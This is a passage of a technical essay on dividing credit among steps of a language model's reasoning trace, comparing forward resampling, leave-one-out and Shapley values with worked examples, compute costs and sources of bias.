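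### The interaction between two steps

All three tables follow from one formula. Write c₁ and c₂ for what each step adds when it joins first, and I for their interaction, which is how much more (or less) they add together than separately:

I = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward resampling | c₁ | c₂ + I |
| Fixed-context leave-one-out | c₁ + I | c₂ + I |
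| Shapley value | c₁ + I/2 | c₂ + I/2 |

The interaction is −0.25 when either step is enough, 0.25 when both are necessary, and −0.5 when step 2 copies step 1. Leave-one-out counts the interaction twice, so its total is too low when the steps overlap and too high when both are necessary. Of the other two rules, the ordinary Shapley value divides an interaction equally, while an ordered one gives it to whichever feature joins last (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023, *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*).

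The same holds for longer traces, where groups of three or more steps can also interact. The Shapley value divides each group's interaction equally among its members, forward resampling assigns all of it to the member the model wrote last, and leave-one-out assigns the full amount to each member.

When interactions are small, the two rules give nearly the same answer. In an example from Moehle and colleagues, a fund's return is 6.4% with neither of two decisions, 5.2% with only the choice of countries, 9.4% with only the choice of stocks, and 8.3% with both. The interaction is 0.1 percentage points. Crediting the decisions in order, countries first, gives −1.2 points to countries and 3.1 to stocks, and the Shapley value gives −1.15 and 3.05.

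Two steps can depend on each other even when their measured interaction is small. Kelen and colleagues point out that the measured interaction is a sum, so if two steps partly repeat each other and partly need each other, the two effects can cancel.

### Two votes out of three

In the majority vote that Serrano describes, two yes votes out of three are enough for a yes. A reasoning model does something similar when it checks an answer three times and goes with the majority. If all three checks come out as yes, the credit each one gets depends on what we assume about a missing vote.

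| Vote | In order, missing votes count as no | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Forward, missing votes are fair coins | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If missing votes count as no, the second vote gets all the credit in written order, because it completes the majority. As before, leave-one-out gives each vote nothing and the Shapley value gives each a third.

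The first column treats a missing vote as no, which is a form of deletion, so it isn't strictly forward resampling credit. If the model votes yes with probability q, the forward credits are 2q(1 − q)² for vote 1, (1 − q)² for vote 2 and 0 for vote 3. When yes votes are rare, vote 2 gets nearly all the credit, as in the first column. Votes 1 and 2 get equal credit at q = 0.5, and vote 1 gets more when q is higher. At q = 0.9, both credits are small (0.018 and 0.010) because the model was likely to reach a majority anyway.

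The votes have the same text and the same role in every version. Their forward credits change with q because forward resampling measures how surprising the path to the majority was. The Shapley values also shrink as q rises, but they stay equal to one another.

### Four copies of one solution

A theorem in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers the general case of duplicates. The paper studies training in which a model writes several solutions to the same problem and receives a reward for each correct one. Over time, the model tends to settle on a few similar solutions and stop exploring others. The paper's method treats the solutions as a team and bases each one's reward on its Shapley value, so the players are whole solutions (rollouts), not steps.

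The value of a team rises when its correct solutions differ in meaning. The method takes an embedding of each solution, rescales it to length 1, and defines the team's value as

v(S) = log det(I + ηL)

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, L contains the similarity between each pair of solutions in S, and η is a positive constant. Wrong solutions count for nothing. For m correct solutions with identical embeddings, the value simplifies to log(1 + ηm), so each further copy adds less than the one before. The theorem gives every copy the same Shapley value:

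φ = (1/m) × log(1 + ηm)

For four copies and η = 1, with natural logarithms, the credits are:

| Copy | Added in order | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.402 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.402 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.223 | 0.402 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.402 |
| Sum | 1.609 | 0.893 | 1.609 |

Leave-one-out treats every copy as the last to join, and its scores add up to only 55% of the team's value. The theorem's proof uses only symmetry and efficiency, so identical players get equal shares under any value function, and the logarithm affects only the total they share. The further result that leave-one-out never exceeds the Shapley value does depend on the logarithm, because it requires diminishing returns. When both coins are necessary, returns increase and leave-one-out gives more than the Shapley value.

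For training, the relative sizes of the credits matter more than their total, because the method keeps the overall reward fixed and divides it in proportion to the credits. When the team contains only the four copies, both rules give each copy a reward of 1. If a fifth correct solution that has nothing in common with them is added, it gets 1.51 and each copy gets 0.87 under the Shapley value. Under leave-one-out, the new solution gets 2.19 and each copy gets 0.70.

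In an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, switching from Shapley values to leave-one-out reduced variety, even though leave-one-out rewards the unusual solution more. A diversity score assigned by another model fell from 2.58 to 2.17, and accuracy on a single attempt fell from 49.0% to 48.2%. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* attributes this to leave-one-out undervaluing shared discoveries. That may be right, but a difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy is weak evidence for it.

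### A necessary step that the model always recovers

In all these cases, the three credits differ because they average over different coalitions. The case of the logical expression that Du and colleagues describe looks similar but has a different cause. A line that works out part of the expression gets no forward credit, because the model would have reached the right answer anyway. One might hope that the Shapley value would give the line credit, since it averages over many more coalitions.

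As a test case, consider the expression "(true or false) and (not false)". The model evaluates the left bracket in step 1 and the right one in step 2, then combines the results into a final answer. We leave the final answer out of the game and have the model regenerate it for each coalition. Suppose the model gets each bracket right 99% of the time and always combines them correctly. Both brackets are true, so an error in either makes the final answer wrong. In the trace we want to explain, the model evaluates both correctly.

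If the model regenerates the missing steps, v(∅) is 0.99² = 0.9801, keeping either step alone gives 0.99, and keeping both gives 1. If we instead delete the missing steps and make the model answer at once, and it can only guess each missing bracket with a fair coin, the values are the same as when both coins are necessary.

| Credit | Regenerated gaps: step 1 | Regenerated gaps: step 2 | Deleted steps: step 1 | Deleted steps: step 2 |
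|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps in written order | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.00995 | 0.00995 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All three rules give each step about 0.01 with regenerated gaps and 25 to 50 times as much with deletion. The disagreement therefore comes from how we fill the gaps, and averaging over more orders does not resolve it.

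This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. As in the formula for filtered credit, when a step is compared with regenerated text, it gets less credit the more likely the model is to write the same step again. If that probability is at least p whatever the earlier text, and the outcome is between 0 and 1, the step can add at most 1 − p to any coalition, so any average over coalitions is also at most 1 − p.

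Deletion measures how much the model needs to have the line in writing, not the line's true importance. The large credits come from the assumption that the model can only guess a missing bracket. A strong model might work out such a short expression without writing anything down, and then deletion would also give the line almost no credit.

Replacing "true" with "false" in the trace and having the model finish from there shows the logical dependence directly, because the answer changes from right to wrong. Even so, the Shapley values are near zero when the gaps are regenerated, which lends some support to Du and colleagues' view that zero credit is not a flaw.

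### The case for root causes

When the rules disagree because of the coalitions, someone has to decide which division of credit is fair. Frye and colleagues argue against equal shares with a case much like the copied coin. They suggest that if one feature completely determines another, one might want to give all the credit to the cause and none to its effect. The symmetry axiom rules this out when the two features carry the same information. Companeetz and colleagues likewise say that equal credit for such features essentially follows from the axiom.

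Frye and colleagues applied this idea to a network trained on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex received relatively little credit under the ordinary Shapley value but the most of any feature under the ordered one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn help to predict income. An analyst looking for discrimination could easily have missed the influence of sex in the ordinary credits.

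Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite order, a "proximate" approach that adds effects before their causes and so favours immediate causes. In the copied-coin case, it would give step 2 the full 0.5 and step 1 nothing. Using a single order therefore favours root causes only if the analyst also chooses to add causes before their effects.

Heskes and colleagues compare ordered and equal credit using a chain in which the season affects the temperature, which affects bicycle rentals. The numbers here are invented, but the calculation is theirs. Suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for every extra degree and ignores the season, and the year's average temperature is 15 degrees. A day in December and a day in October are both 13 degrees, but the normal temperature is 5 degrees in December and 16 in October. The model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for both days.

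| Rule | December: season | December: temperature | October: season | October: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps without regard to context | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Left-to-right removal, all orders | −500 | +300 | +50 | −250 |
| Left-to-right removal, season first | −1,000 | +800 | +100 | −300 |

Putting the season first makes the December credits easy to interpret. The time of year reduced rentals by 1,000, and unusually warm weather added back 800. Averaging over both orders moves half of the season's effect to the temperature. The averaged figures are harder to interpret, but Heskes and colleagues preferred this rule for their real rental data because it balanced the two features, whereas the ordered rule heavily emphasized the season. They acknowledge that user studies are needed to confirm whether people find such explanations more helpful.

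### When time order favours the last step

Kelen and colleagues show that being added first can put a feature at a disadvantage, contrary to what the argument for root causes assumes. In their example, an engineer wants to know why a mobile phone user has a poor connection. The settings of a base station affect its load and interference, which affect the quality of the radio channel, which affects the user. To find the settings at fault, the engineer adds the features in causal order.

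This works as long as the later features mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. If features explain more together than separately, the interaction is positive and the later one gets the credit for it. In one example, two independent random numbers have the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, and the outcome is proportional to the square of their sum. The numbers have identical roles, but the one added last is credited with three times as much of the variation in the outcome as the first. If the outcome is their product, the last one gets all the credit.

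The coin examples behave the same way over all the traces the model might write. When either coin is enough and both show 1, step 2 gets no credit, but it decides the outcome whenever step 1 shows 0. Across all traces, step 2 accounts for twice as much of the variance in the outcome as step 1, just as it does when both coins are necessary. In general, a step that is independent of earlier ones never loses credit on average by coming later. Forward resampling favours early steps on average only where later steps repeat what the early ones determined.

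Kelen and colleagues recommend using ordered values with models that add up a separate function of each feature, because such models leave out most of the troublesome interactions. This is reasonable advice for an engineer who can choose which model to train, but someone explaining a trace has to work with the language model as it is.

### Links of zero strength

In Heskes and colleagues' XOR example, putting one binary number first moved all its credit to the other. They also vary how strongly the first number affects the second, and find that ordered credit can jump when nothing real has changed. Suppose both numbers are 0, and the outcome is 1 when they match. They match with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the strength of the causal link from the first number to the second.

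| Link from number 1 to number 2 | Credits over all orders | Credits with number 1 first |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0 and 0.4 |
| ε = 0.02 | 0.25 and 0.24 | 0 and 0.49 |
| ε = 0, but the analyst still draws the link | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| No link drawn | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In both of the last two rows, the numbers are unrelated. The only difference is that the analyst has drawn an arrow between them, which fixes the order in which they join, and number 1's credit falls from 0.25 to 0. The average over all orders changes smoothly as the link weakens and gives equal shares when there is no link. Heskes and colleagues reverse the outcome in their calculation, which only changes the signs. Their simulations with trained neural networks showed the same jump in credit.

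The order of a trace is known, but it can still be arbitrary. A model evaluating two independent brackets could have started with either one, and the link between them would have been very weak either way. If both are necessary, the bracket it happened to write second gets the larger forward credit, even though the order reflects little of the problem's structure.

One remedy is to average the credits over both orders of the independent steps while keeping the rest in written order. For two coins that are both necessary, this gives 0.375 each. But the analyst then has to decide how weak the link between two steps must be for them to count as independent, and the credits jump at that threshold. The calculation also requires the value of keeping step 2 without step 1, which prefix values don't provide.

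### How people assign credit

Heskes and colleagues cite Spellman's *Crediting Causality* (1997) for the idea that people tend to blame the root cause in a chain of events. Spellman's more specific hypothesis is that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened, and then assign causality according to these relative contributions. This closely matches forward resampling.

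In four experiments, college students followed this pattern in two kinds of sequence. Earlier research had suggested that people favour the last event when the events don't cause one another and the first event when they do. Spellman's rule can explain both tendencies, because the largest change in probability can come at either end. For example, the second toss changes the probability most when both coins are necessary, but only step 1 changes it when step 2 copies step 1.

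The experiments therefore support forward resampling as a model of how people assign credit more than they support the idea that people generally prefer root causes. But psychologists later found shortcomings in the hypothesis, and even a perfect account of people's judgements wouldn't show that those judgements are fair.

### Which question each credit answers

Which answer is fair depends largely on what the credit is for. Forward resampling credit shows where the outcome was settled. If a developer wants to find where a model's reasoning went wrong, a later sentence that repeats the error should get little credit, even if the final answer quotes it. Splitting the credit equally between the two sentences would make the original error harder to find.

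Leave-one-out credit shows how redoing one step would change the outcome if the rest stayed the same, which is useful to someone editing a finished text. When two steps are both necessary, redoing either puts the result at risk. It doesn't matter that their credits add up to more than the total, just as two members of a committee can each have a veto.

The Shapley value divides an outcome among contributors who should count equally if they contribute equally. Moehle and colleagues mention bonus payments as one use, and the reward for four copies of a solution is another. In such cases the amount to divide is fixed, and giving one contributor more only because of its position in the order would be unfair.

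When one model wrote every step of a trace, nobody is treated unfairly if the second of two equivalent sentences gets zero credit. The argument from fairness is stronger when the parts have different authors, such as blocks of instructions from several people or messages from several models. For an ordinary chain of reasoning, symmetry is useful mainly as a safeguard against reading too much into the order in which the model happened to write independent steps.

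## What each method costs

The choice between these methods also depends on how much computing an analyst has available. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For a trace of that size, sampling 100 rollouts from the start of every sentence takes 14,400 rollouts. These range in length from the whole trace to a single sentence, so they average about 2,100 tokens if new text is about as long as the text it replaces. The total is roughly 30 million tokens, over 7,000 times the length of the trace.

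Resampling compute grows with the square of the trace's length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many starting points and twice as much text to rewrite from each. To save compute, Du and colleagues left out reasoning-mode traces with more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total. Those are probably the traces where the model had the most difficulty, so their reasoning-mode results are weaker evidence about such cases.

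An exact Shapley value for the 144-sentence trace requires v(S) for 2¹⁴⁴ coalitions, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a billion coalitions per second, the calculation would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. A fair comparison would measure the compute each method needs to reach the same precision, because the 30 million tokens produce only an estimate.

### Small credits among many steps

With m rollouts in each batch, the standard error of a forward resampling credit is

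√( [ Vₜ(1 − Vₜ) + Vₜ₋₁(1 − Vₜ₋₁) ] / m )

When the chance of success is near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two estimated success rates is about 0.07 with 100 rollouts per estimate and 0.1 with 50. It is smaller when the chance is near 0% or 100%, for example 0.04 with 100 rollouts per estimate at 90%. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

An error of 0.07 is tolerable for one step chosen in advance, since 100 rollouts per batch are enough to detect a credit of 0.2 about 80% of the time. Searching a whole trace is harder because, with a cut-off of two standard errors, about seven of the 144 sentences will seem to matter even if none does, and the largest false credit will typically be about 0.2. In a trace of 300 steps with 50 rollouts each, the largest false credit will typically be about 0.3, roughly the same as the median credit of the steps that Du and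 colleagues labelled consequential (about 0.31).

The squared credits in a trace add up to at most 0.25 on average, as shown earlier. With 100 rollouts per sentence, the squared errors can add up to 0.72, so most of the variation in a chart of raw credits may be noise.

Stricter tests remove the false alarms but also miss most of the real effects. In simulations by Du and colleagues, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many steps reduced false alarms to at most 0.2% of flat traces, but the corrected tests detected fewer than 5% of jumps of size 0.2. Changepoint detection does better because it pools the rollouts of neighbouring steps.

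### Sampled Shapley values cost about the same

Only exact Shapley values require evaluating exponentially many coalitions. The Shapley value of step i can be estimated by drawing a random order of the steps, then running one rollout with the steps before i and another with those steps and i. The second outcome minus the first is an unbiased estimate, even with only one rollout per coalition.

If each outcome is 0 or 1, the standard error after 100 orders is at most 0.1, as shown earlier, however many steps the trace has. The error is usually smaller than this limit. Write a for the value of the coalition with step i and b for its value without. Then

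Var(D) = E[ a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) ] + Var(a − b)

where the average and the second variance are taken over orders. The first term is noise from the rollouts and is at most 0.5. The second shows how much the step's contribution varies from one order to another. If all the chances are near one half and the contributions vary little, the variance is about 0.5 and the standard error after 100 orders is 0.07, the same as for forward resampling with 100 rollouts.

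Both methods also generate the same number of tokens. Forward resampling in effect adds the steps 100 times in written order, while the Shapley estimate adds them in 100 random orders. In both cases, each pass goes through coalitions of every size, so the model rewrites the same number of sentences. The Shapley estimate requires processing more input, because the model has to process the kept sentences again after every new gap, but processing input takes much less compute than generating text.

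| Calculation for 144 sentences | Rollouts | Tokens written | Standard error near one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward resampling, 50 per sentence | 7,200 | 15 million | 0.10 |
| Forward resampling, 100 per sentence | 14,400 | 30 million | 0.07 |
| Forward resampling, 392 per sentence | 56,000 | 120 million | 0.04 |
| Shapley value, 100 random orders | 14,400 | 30 million | 0.07 |
| Shapley value, 125,000 random orders | 18 million | 38 billion | 0.002 |

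The last row matters because Shapley values in a long trace can be very small. If a trace raises the chance of success by 0.6 in total, the average credit is 0.6/144, or about 0.004, which an error of 0.07 would hide. Forward resampling has the same average credit, but it often concentrates the total in a few steps, whose larger credits are easier to detect. Shapley values for single sentences are therefore hard to estimate mainly because the credits are so small, rather than because there are so many coalitions.

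Companeetz and colleagues prove a similar result for asymmetric Shapley values, where one samples only from the permitted orders. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value. Here, it implies that about 1,730 random orders are enough to bring all 144 credits within 0.1 of their true values at once, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 steps, the number rises only to about 2,120 orders, although each order then takes far more computation.

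### When one rollout is not enough

This argument holds only if the outcome is a probability or another bounded average, and if the software can carry out the gap-filling method directly. Left-to-right removal and deletion both meet the second condition.

Left-to-right removal also requires a fixed number of slots for the missing steps. If a coalition contains sentences 1 and 5, the model must write exactly three sentences between them before the software inserts sentence 5, even if it would otherwise have written two or six. After the last kept sentence, the model can continue freely, as in forward resampling. A different slot rule would define a different v(S) and so a different Shapley value.

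KL scores lose the advantage because a divergence is not an average of outcomes. A single rollout gives one answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0, which is a very poor estimate of the true distribution. Even large batches give biased scores. If a step has no effect and there are k common answers, the KL divergence between two batches of m rollouts averages about (k − 1)/m. With five answers and 100 rollouts per batch, this is 0.04, about half the score of a step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 70%. A Shapley value based on KL divergence would therefore need a large batch for every coalition. With 100 rollouts per coalition, sampling 100 orders would take 3 billion tokens.

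Conditional removal fails with only one sample. It weights the sampled outcomes and divides by the sum of the weights, so a single sample's weight cancels and leaves the unweighted outcome. The calculation then estimates left-to-right removal.

Suppose a model writes a random 0 or 1, with equal probability, in step 1 and copies it in step 2 with 99% accuracy, and the outcome is the number in step 1. If we keep only a 1 in step 2, the conditional value is 0.99, but single samples average 0.5. More samples reduce the bias, but a long kept text can require impractically many. Chen and colleagues note that, in practice, researchers estimate conditional values by fitting separate models.

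### Fewer players and better-chosen coalitions

The simplest way to get larger credits with the same token budget is to group the sentences. If we divide the 144 sentences into ten blocks, one random order takes about 23,000 tokens instead of 300,000. With 30 million tokens, we can then sample about 1,300 orders, which gives a standard error of 0.02, and the average credit rises to 0.06. Grouping loses detail, and merging some sentences can change the Shapley values of the others, so the analyst should choose the blocks before looking at the results.

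*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups image patches in this way. It uses Shapley values to measure how far each part of the input pulls a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, towards the answer it would give without seeing the picture. The paper averages these values into one bias score per example. Three groupings, with between 12 and about 71 image regions, ranked the examples almost identically by this score (rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991). This supports grouping for an overall score, but it doesn't show that the values for individual regions are equally stable.

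Another option is to choose the coalitions more carefully. *SalaMAnder* uses stratified sampling, which takes a set number of coalitions of each size. Paired sampling follows each random order with its reverse, or each coalition with the set of players it leaves out, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do. Reversing the order changes which of two steps joins later, so each step gets credit for their interaction in exactly one of the two orders. If no group of three or more steps interacts and the values of v are exact, one pair of orders gives the exact Shapley value.

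But with single rollouts, both techniques reduce only the second term of the variance formula. If a step's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1, that term is 0.01, while rollout noise can add 0.5 to the variance. Even perfect stratification would then remove only about 2% of the total. Both techniques are much more useful when the outcome is a log-probability that the model can compute without sampling.

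Reusing generated text saves more computation. When step i joins a coalition under left-to-right removal, the text before it doesn't have to change, so the software can keep that text and regenerate only the later gaps. Each rollout still has the right distribution, so the estimate stays unbiased, and on average the model generates about half as much text.

### Scoring text instead of writing it

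AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoids writing altogether. It goes through these steps:

1. Divide the prompt and the trace into units, such as sentences.
2. Delete one unit and have the model read the rest, recording the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit.
3. Put the unit back and repeat with the next one.
4. For each later unit, fit a linear model that predicts its log-probability from which earlier units are present. The coefficients are the credits.

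When we delete a unit, one forward pass scores the effect on every later unit, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of units. For our trace, deleting each sentence once requires the model to read about 600,000 tokens and write none, and it gives a credit for each of the 10,296 pairs of an earlier and a later sentence. Forward resampling requires the model to write 30 million tokens and gives only 144 credits for the answer, though its rollouts can also show effects on later sentences.

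In its default form, AttriCoT computes fixed-context leave-one-out credit. When each reading lacks one unit and the regression has no penalty, the linear model fits the data perfectly, and each coefficient is the drop in log-probability from removing that unit. Like other leave-one-out methods, it can therefore give too little credit to two sentences that state the same fact, because removing one leaves the other in place.

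A second version also deletes random pairs of units, which doubles the number of readings. On GSM8K this improved the test score by less than 1%, possibly because a linear model can't represent an interaction even when the data contain one. The paper lists the linear equations and the simple deletions as limitations.

The credits were tested by deleting the highest-ranked units and measuring how far the log-probability of the later text fell. AttriCoT beat the attention-masking method of Bogdan and colleagues in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT also ranks units by how deleting them affects log-probability. The test also doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same answer by another route, which rollouts are meant to measure.

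Forced answers take little compute too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses them to show that the answer typically settles well before the reasoning ends, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

An analyst could use the same signal to decide where to stop resampling, but skipping the last 55% of the starting points saves only about 30% of the tokens, because the late rollouts are short. Stopping each rollout when its answer settles would save up to 55%, but it would miss any later change in the answer.

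### Learned explainers

For many examples, it may be worth training a second network to predict the credits, as Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues do with Seq2SHAP. They first estimate Shapley values with KernelSHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee that samples coalitions and uses weighted regression to find the credits that best fit the coalitions' values. They then train a small network to predict these estimates from the vision-language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes its input. After training, explaining a new example takes two runs of the vision-language model and one of the small network.

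Their value function is based on KL divergence but needs no rollouts, because the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", and one run of the model gives its exact probability.

The table compares the methods on two sets of questions about pictures. Each correlation measures how closely a method's bias scores match those computed from 1,500 coalitions.

| Method | Runs of the large model | Seconds per example | Correlation on POPE | Correlation on VLind-Bench-LP |
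|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 coalitions | 1,500 | 23.37 | reference | reference |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 200 | 3.30 | 0.9940 | 0.9955 |
| Seq2SHAP | 2 | 0.13 | 0.9887 | 0.9914 |

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues describe Seq2SHAP as 187 times as fast as KernelSHAP, based on the first row. The second row is a fairer comparison, because KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions already gives slightly better agreement than Seq2SHAP. Seq2SHAP is about 26 times as fast in that comparison. The correlations are for the overall bias score, where errors in the credit given to individual words or image regions can cancel out.

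Training Seq2SHAP took over 4.6 million runs of the large model, with 512 coalitions evaluated for each of more than 9,000 examples. Compared with KernelSHAP at 200 coalitions, it saves runs only after explaining about 23,000 examples. The explainer also works for only one model and has been tested only on yes-or-no questions.

In principle, a similar explainer could predict credits for reasoning traces. It can be trained on noisy labels if they are roughly unbiased, as estimates from single rollouts are. But generating 512 rollouts for each of 10,000 traces would take about 11 billion tokens, enough to resample about 350 traces in full. An explainer would therefore make sense for monitoring a model in regular use, but not for studying a few dozen traces.

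### Probes that predict importance

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes to predict the importance scores that resampling gives to sentences, and reports that this takes many orders of magnitude less compute. The paper also argues that if activations predict the scores, the scores probably reflect something real about the model's computation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because plans tend to score higher than calculations, so a probe that only recognised plans would have some success.

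*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* reports that, on a related task, probes classify reasoning steps as important or removable with at least 80% accuracy, before the model has written the steps that follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model that saw only the text, reached at most 60%. The probes' accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points without access to the earlier reasoning, so they rely on more than the step's wording.

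But a step counts as "important" here if the model can't answer correctly without it, which differs from forward resampling credit. The probes' task was also easier than real use because it excluded borderline steps and had equal numbers of important and removable ones.

The equal numbers matter because consequential steps are rare. Suppose a probe for forward resampling credit correctly classified 80% of consequential steps and 80% of the others, and 2% of steps were consequential. It would flag about 21% of all steps, and only one in 13 of those would be consequential. The probe could still help decide where to resample. In a 144-sentence trace, it would flag about 31 sentences. Resampling only those would take at most 62 batches of rollouts instead of 144, but would miss a fifth of the consequential steps.

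### Exact algorithms and hardness results

For some simple models, exact Shapley values can be computed without evaluating every coalition. The difficulty depends on the model and the distribution of its inputs. Companeetz and colleagues explain that when the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for decision trees but intractable for neural networks in general.

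Dependence between inputs makes exact calculation harder. Under a naive Bayes distribution, where one feature influences all the others and they have no other links, computing conditional Shapley values exactly is #P-hard even for a model that reads a single feature. An efficient exact algorithm would also solve a large class of counting problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. However, each v(S) is easy to compute under this distribution, so sampling a few hundred feature orders still gives a good estimate.

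Shapley values for sequences can be computed efficiently in some cases. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) assumes that each symbol depends only on the one before it. It gives efficient algorithms for decision trees and for weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time while moving between a finite number of states. The method extends to n-gram models in which each symbol depends on a small number of earlier ones.

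*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) ranks input distributions by how hard they make Shapley values to compute. An algorithm for hidden Markov models, where the symbols depend on an unseen state, also works for Markovian distributions and independent inputs. If the computation is hard for one of these distributions, it is also hard for the more general ones.

A language model is far outside these cases, because a token can depend on text thousands of tokens earlier. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about 10¹⁴ three-token contexts. One could train a small automaton to imitate the language model and compute the automaton's Shapley values exactly, but those values would explain the automaton rather than the language model.

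Asymmetric Shapley values can be easier to compute than ordinary ones because they use fewer orderings of the features. Companeetz and colleagues prove that, under a naive Bayes distribution and with the common cause required to join first, asymmetric values are tractable for every type of model whose ordinary Shapley values are tractable with independent inputs. This holds because the other features are independent once the common cause is known.

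When the causal graph is shaped like a tree, Shapley values can be computed by grouping all the orders in which the same features come before a given one, since that feature's contribution is the same in each. One test network had 7.41 × 10¹¹ permitted orders but only about 2,000 such groups per feature. Sampling 1,000 orders instead gave an average relative error of about 8%.

Grouping orders can also help with prompts. The six orders of three independent blocks of instructions involve only eight coalitions, and the orders of n blocks involve 2ⁿ. The trace itself has only one permitted order, so there is nothing to group.

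## Bias when the context is unlike what the model writes

More rollouts reduce the noise in a credit, but they don't remove bias. One source of bias is an off-distribution context, which is text that the model is given but would rarely or never have written itself under that prompt. A language model will continue any text, and its rollouts accurately show how it does so. The bias appears when we use its continuations of unfamiliar text to measure what a step did in the original trace.

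Models react to unfamiliar text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. In a comparison across sizes, this gap was close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters and largest for models of about 70 billion, so the bias may be worse for larger models. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after inserted text differs from its natural behaviour.

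### When a method leaves the model's own distribution

Forward resampling avoids this bias if we keep the same prompt and sampling settings, because it uses only prefixes of the model's own trace. This holds even for an unusual trace, because a prefix's rarity doesn't change how the model continues it.

| What the model continues | Off-distribution? |
|---|---|
| A prefix of its own trace, with the same prompt and settings | No |
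| Text by a person or another model | Yes |
| Its own trace under a changed prompt | Yes, to a degree that depends on the change |
| Its own trace at a different temperature | Yes, often mildly |
| Its own trace after someone edited an earlier step | Yes |
| A trace with one step replaced and the later steps kept | Usually |
| A Shapley coalition with blanks or deletions | Yes, unless nothing is missing |
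| A Shapley coalition under left-to-right removal | Usually, if a kept step follows a gap |
| A Shapley coalition under conditional removal | No, if the sampling is exact |

The temperature setting controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. G. and Lindsey found that a model without chat training grows steadily more confident as it writes at a low temperature, so rollouts that continue such text at a normal temperature may vary less than usual.

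The software that runs the model also matters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two programs that run the same model on the same text, one to generate it and one to train on it. Their probabilities differ, sometimes enough to change which token is most likely. This can affect an analyst who gets a trace from a provider and resamples it elsewhere, but not one who uses the same program for both the trace and the rollouts.

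Fixed-context replacement and most Shapley coalitions create this mismatch by design, because a kept step may not fit what now comes before it. In the earlier coin example, the copied 1 could follow a 0. Only prefixes have no gap before a kept step, and they are rare among Shapley coalitions. One random order of 144 steps goes through 145 coalitions, and on average barely more than two of them are prefixes. The empty coalition and the complete trace account for two.

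### How large the error can be

Let P be the distribution of replacements that the model would write, and Q the distribution that the analyst uses instead. The total variation distance measures how much they differ:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The sum runs over all possible replacements z. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no text in common. Now let f(z) be the expected outcome when the model continues after z. The error from using Q instead of P has a limit:

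|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ TV(P, Q) × (largest f − smallest f)

Turning P into Q moves a share TV(P, Q) of the probability from some texts to others, and each move can change the outcome by at most the outcome's full range.

Suppose we save compute by having a smaller model write the replacements, and the distance is 0.1. The prefix value after the original step is 0.7, and the model's own replacements would average 0.5, so the true credit is 0.2. In the worst case, the smaller model shifts 10% of the probability from texts that always lead to success to texts that never do. The average then falls to 0.4, and the credit rises to 0.3. If the shift goes the other way, the credit falls to 0.1.

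An error of 0.1 is as large as the cut-off Du and colleagues use for a consequential step. Most Shapley contributions are differences between two values that both come from text with gaps, so the same mismatch can change a contribution by up to 0.2.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) gives a bound with the same term, written as 2B × TV for predictions between −B and B. Probabilities range only from 0 to 1, so we can halve this bound for success rates.

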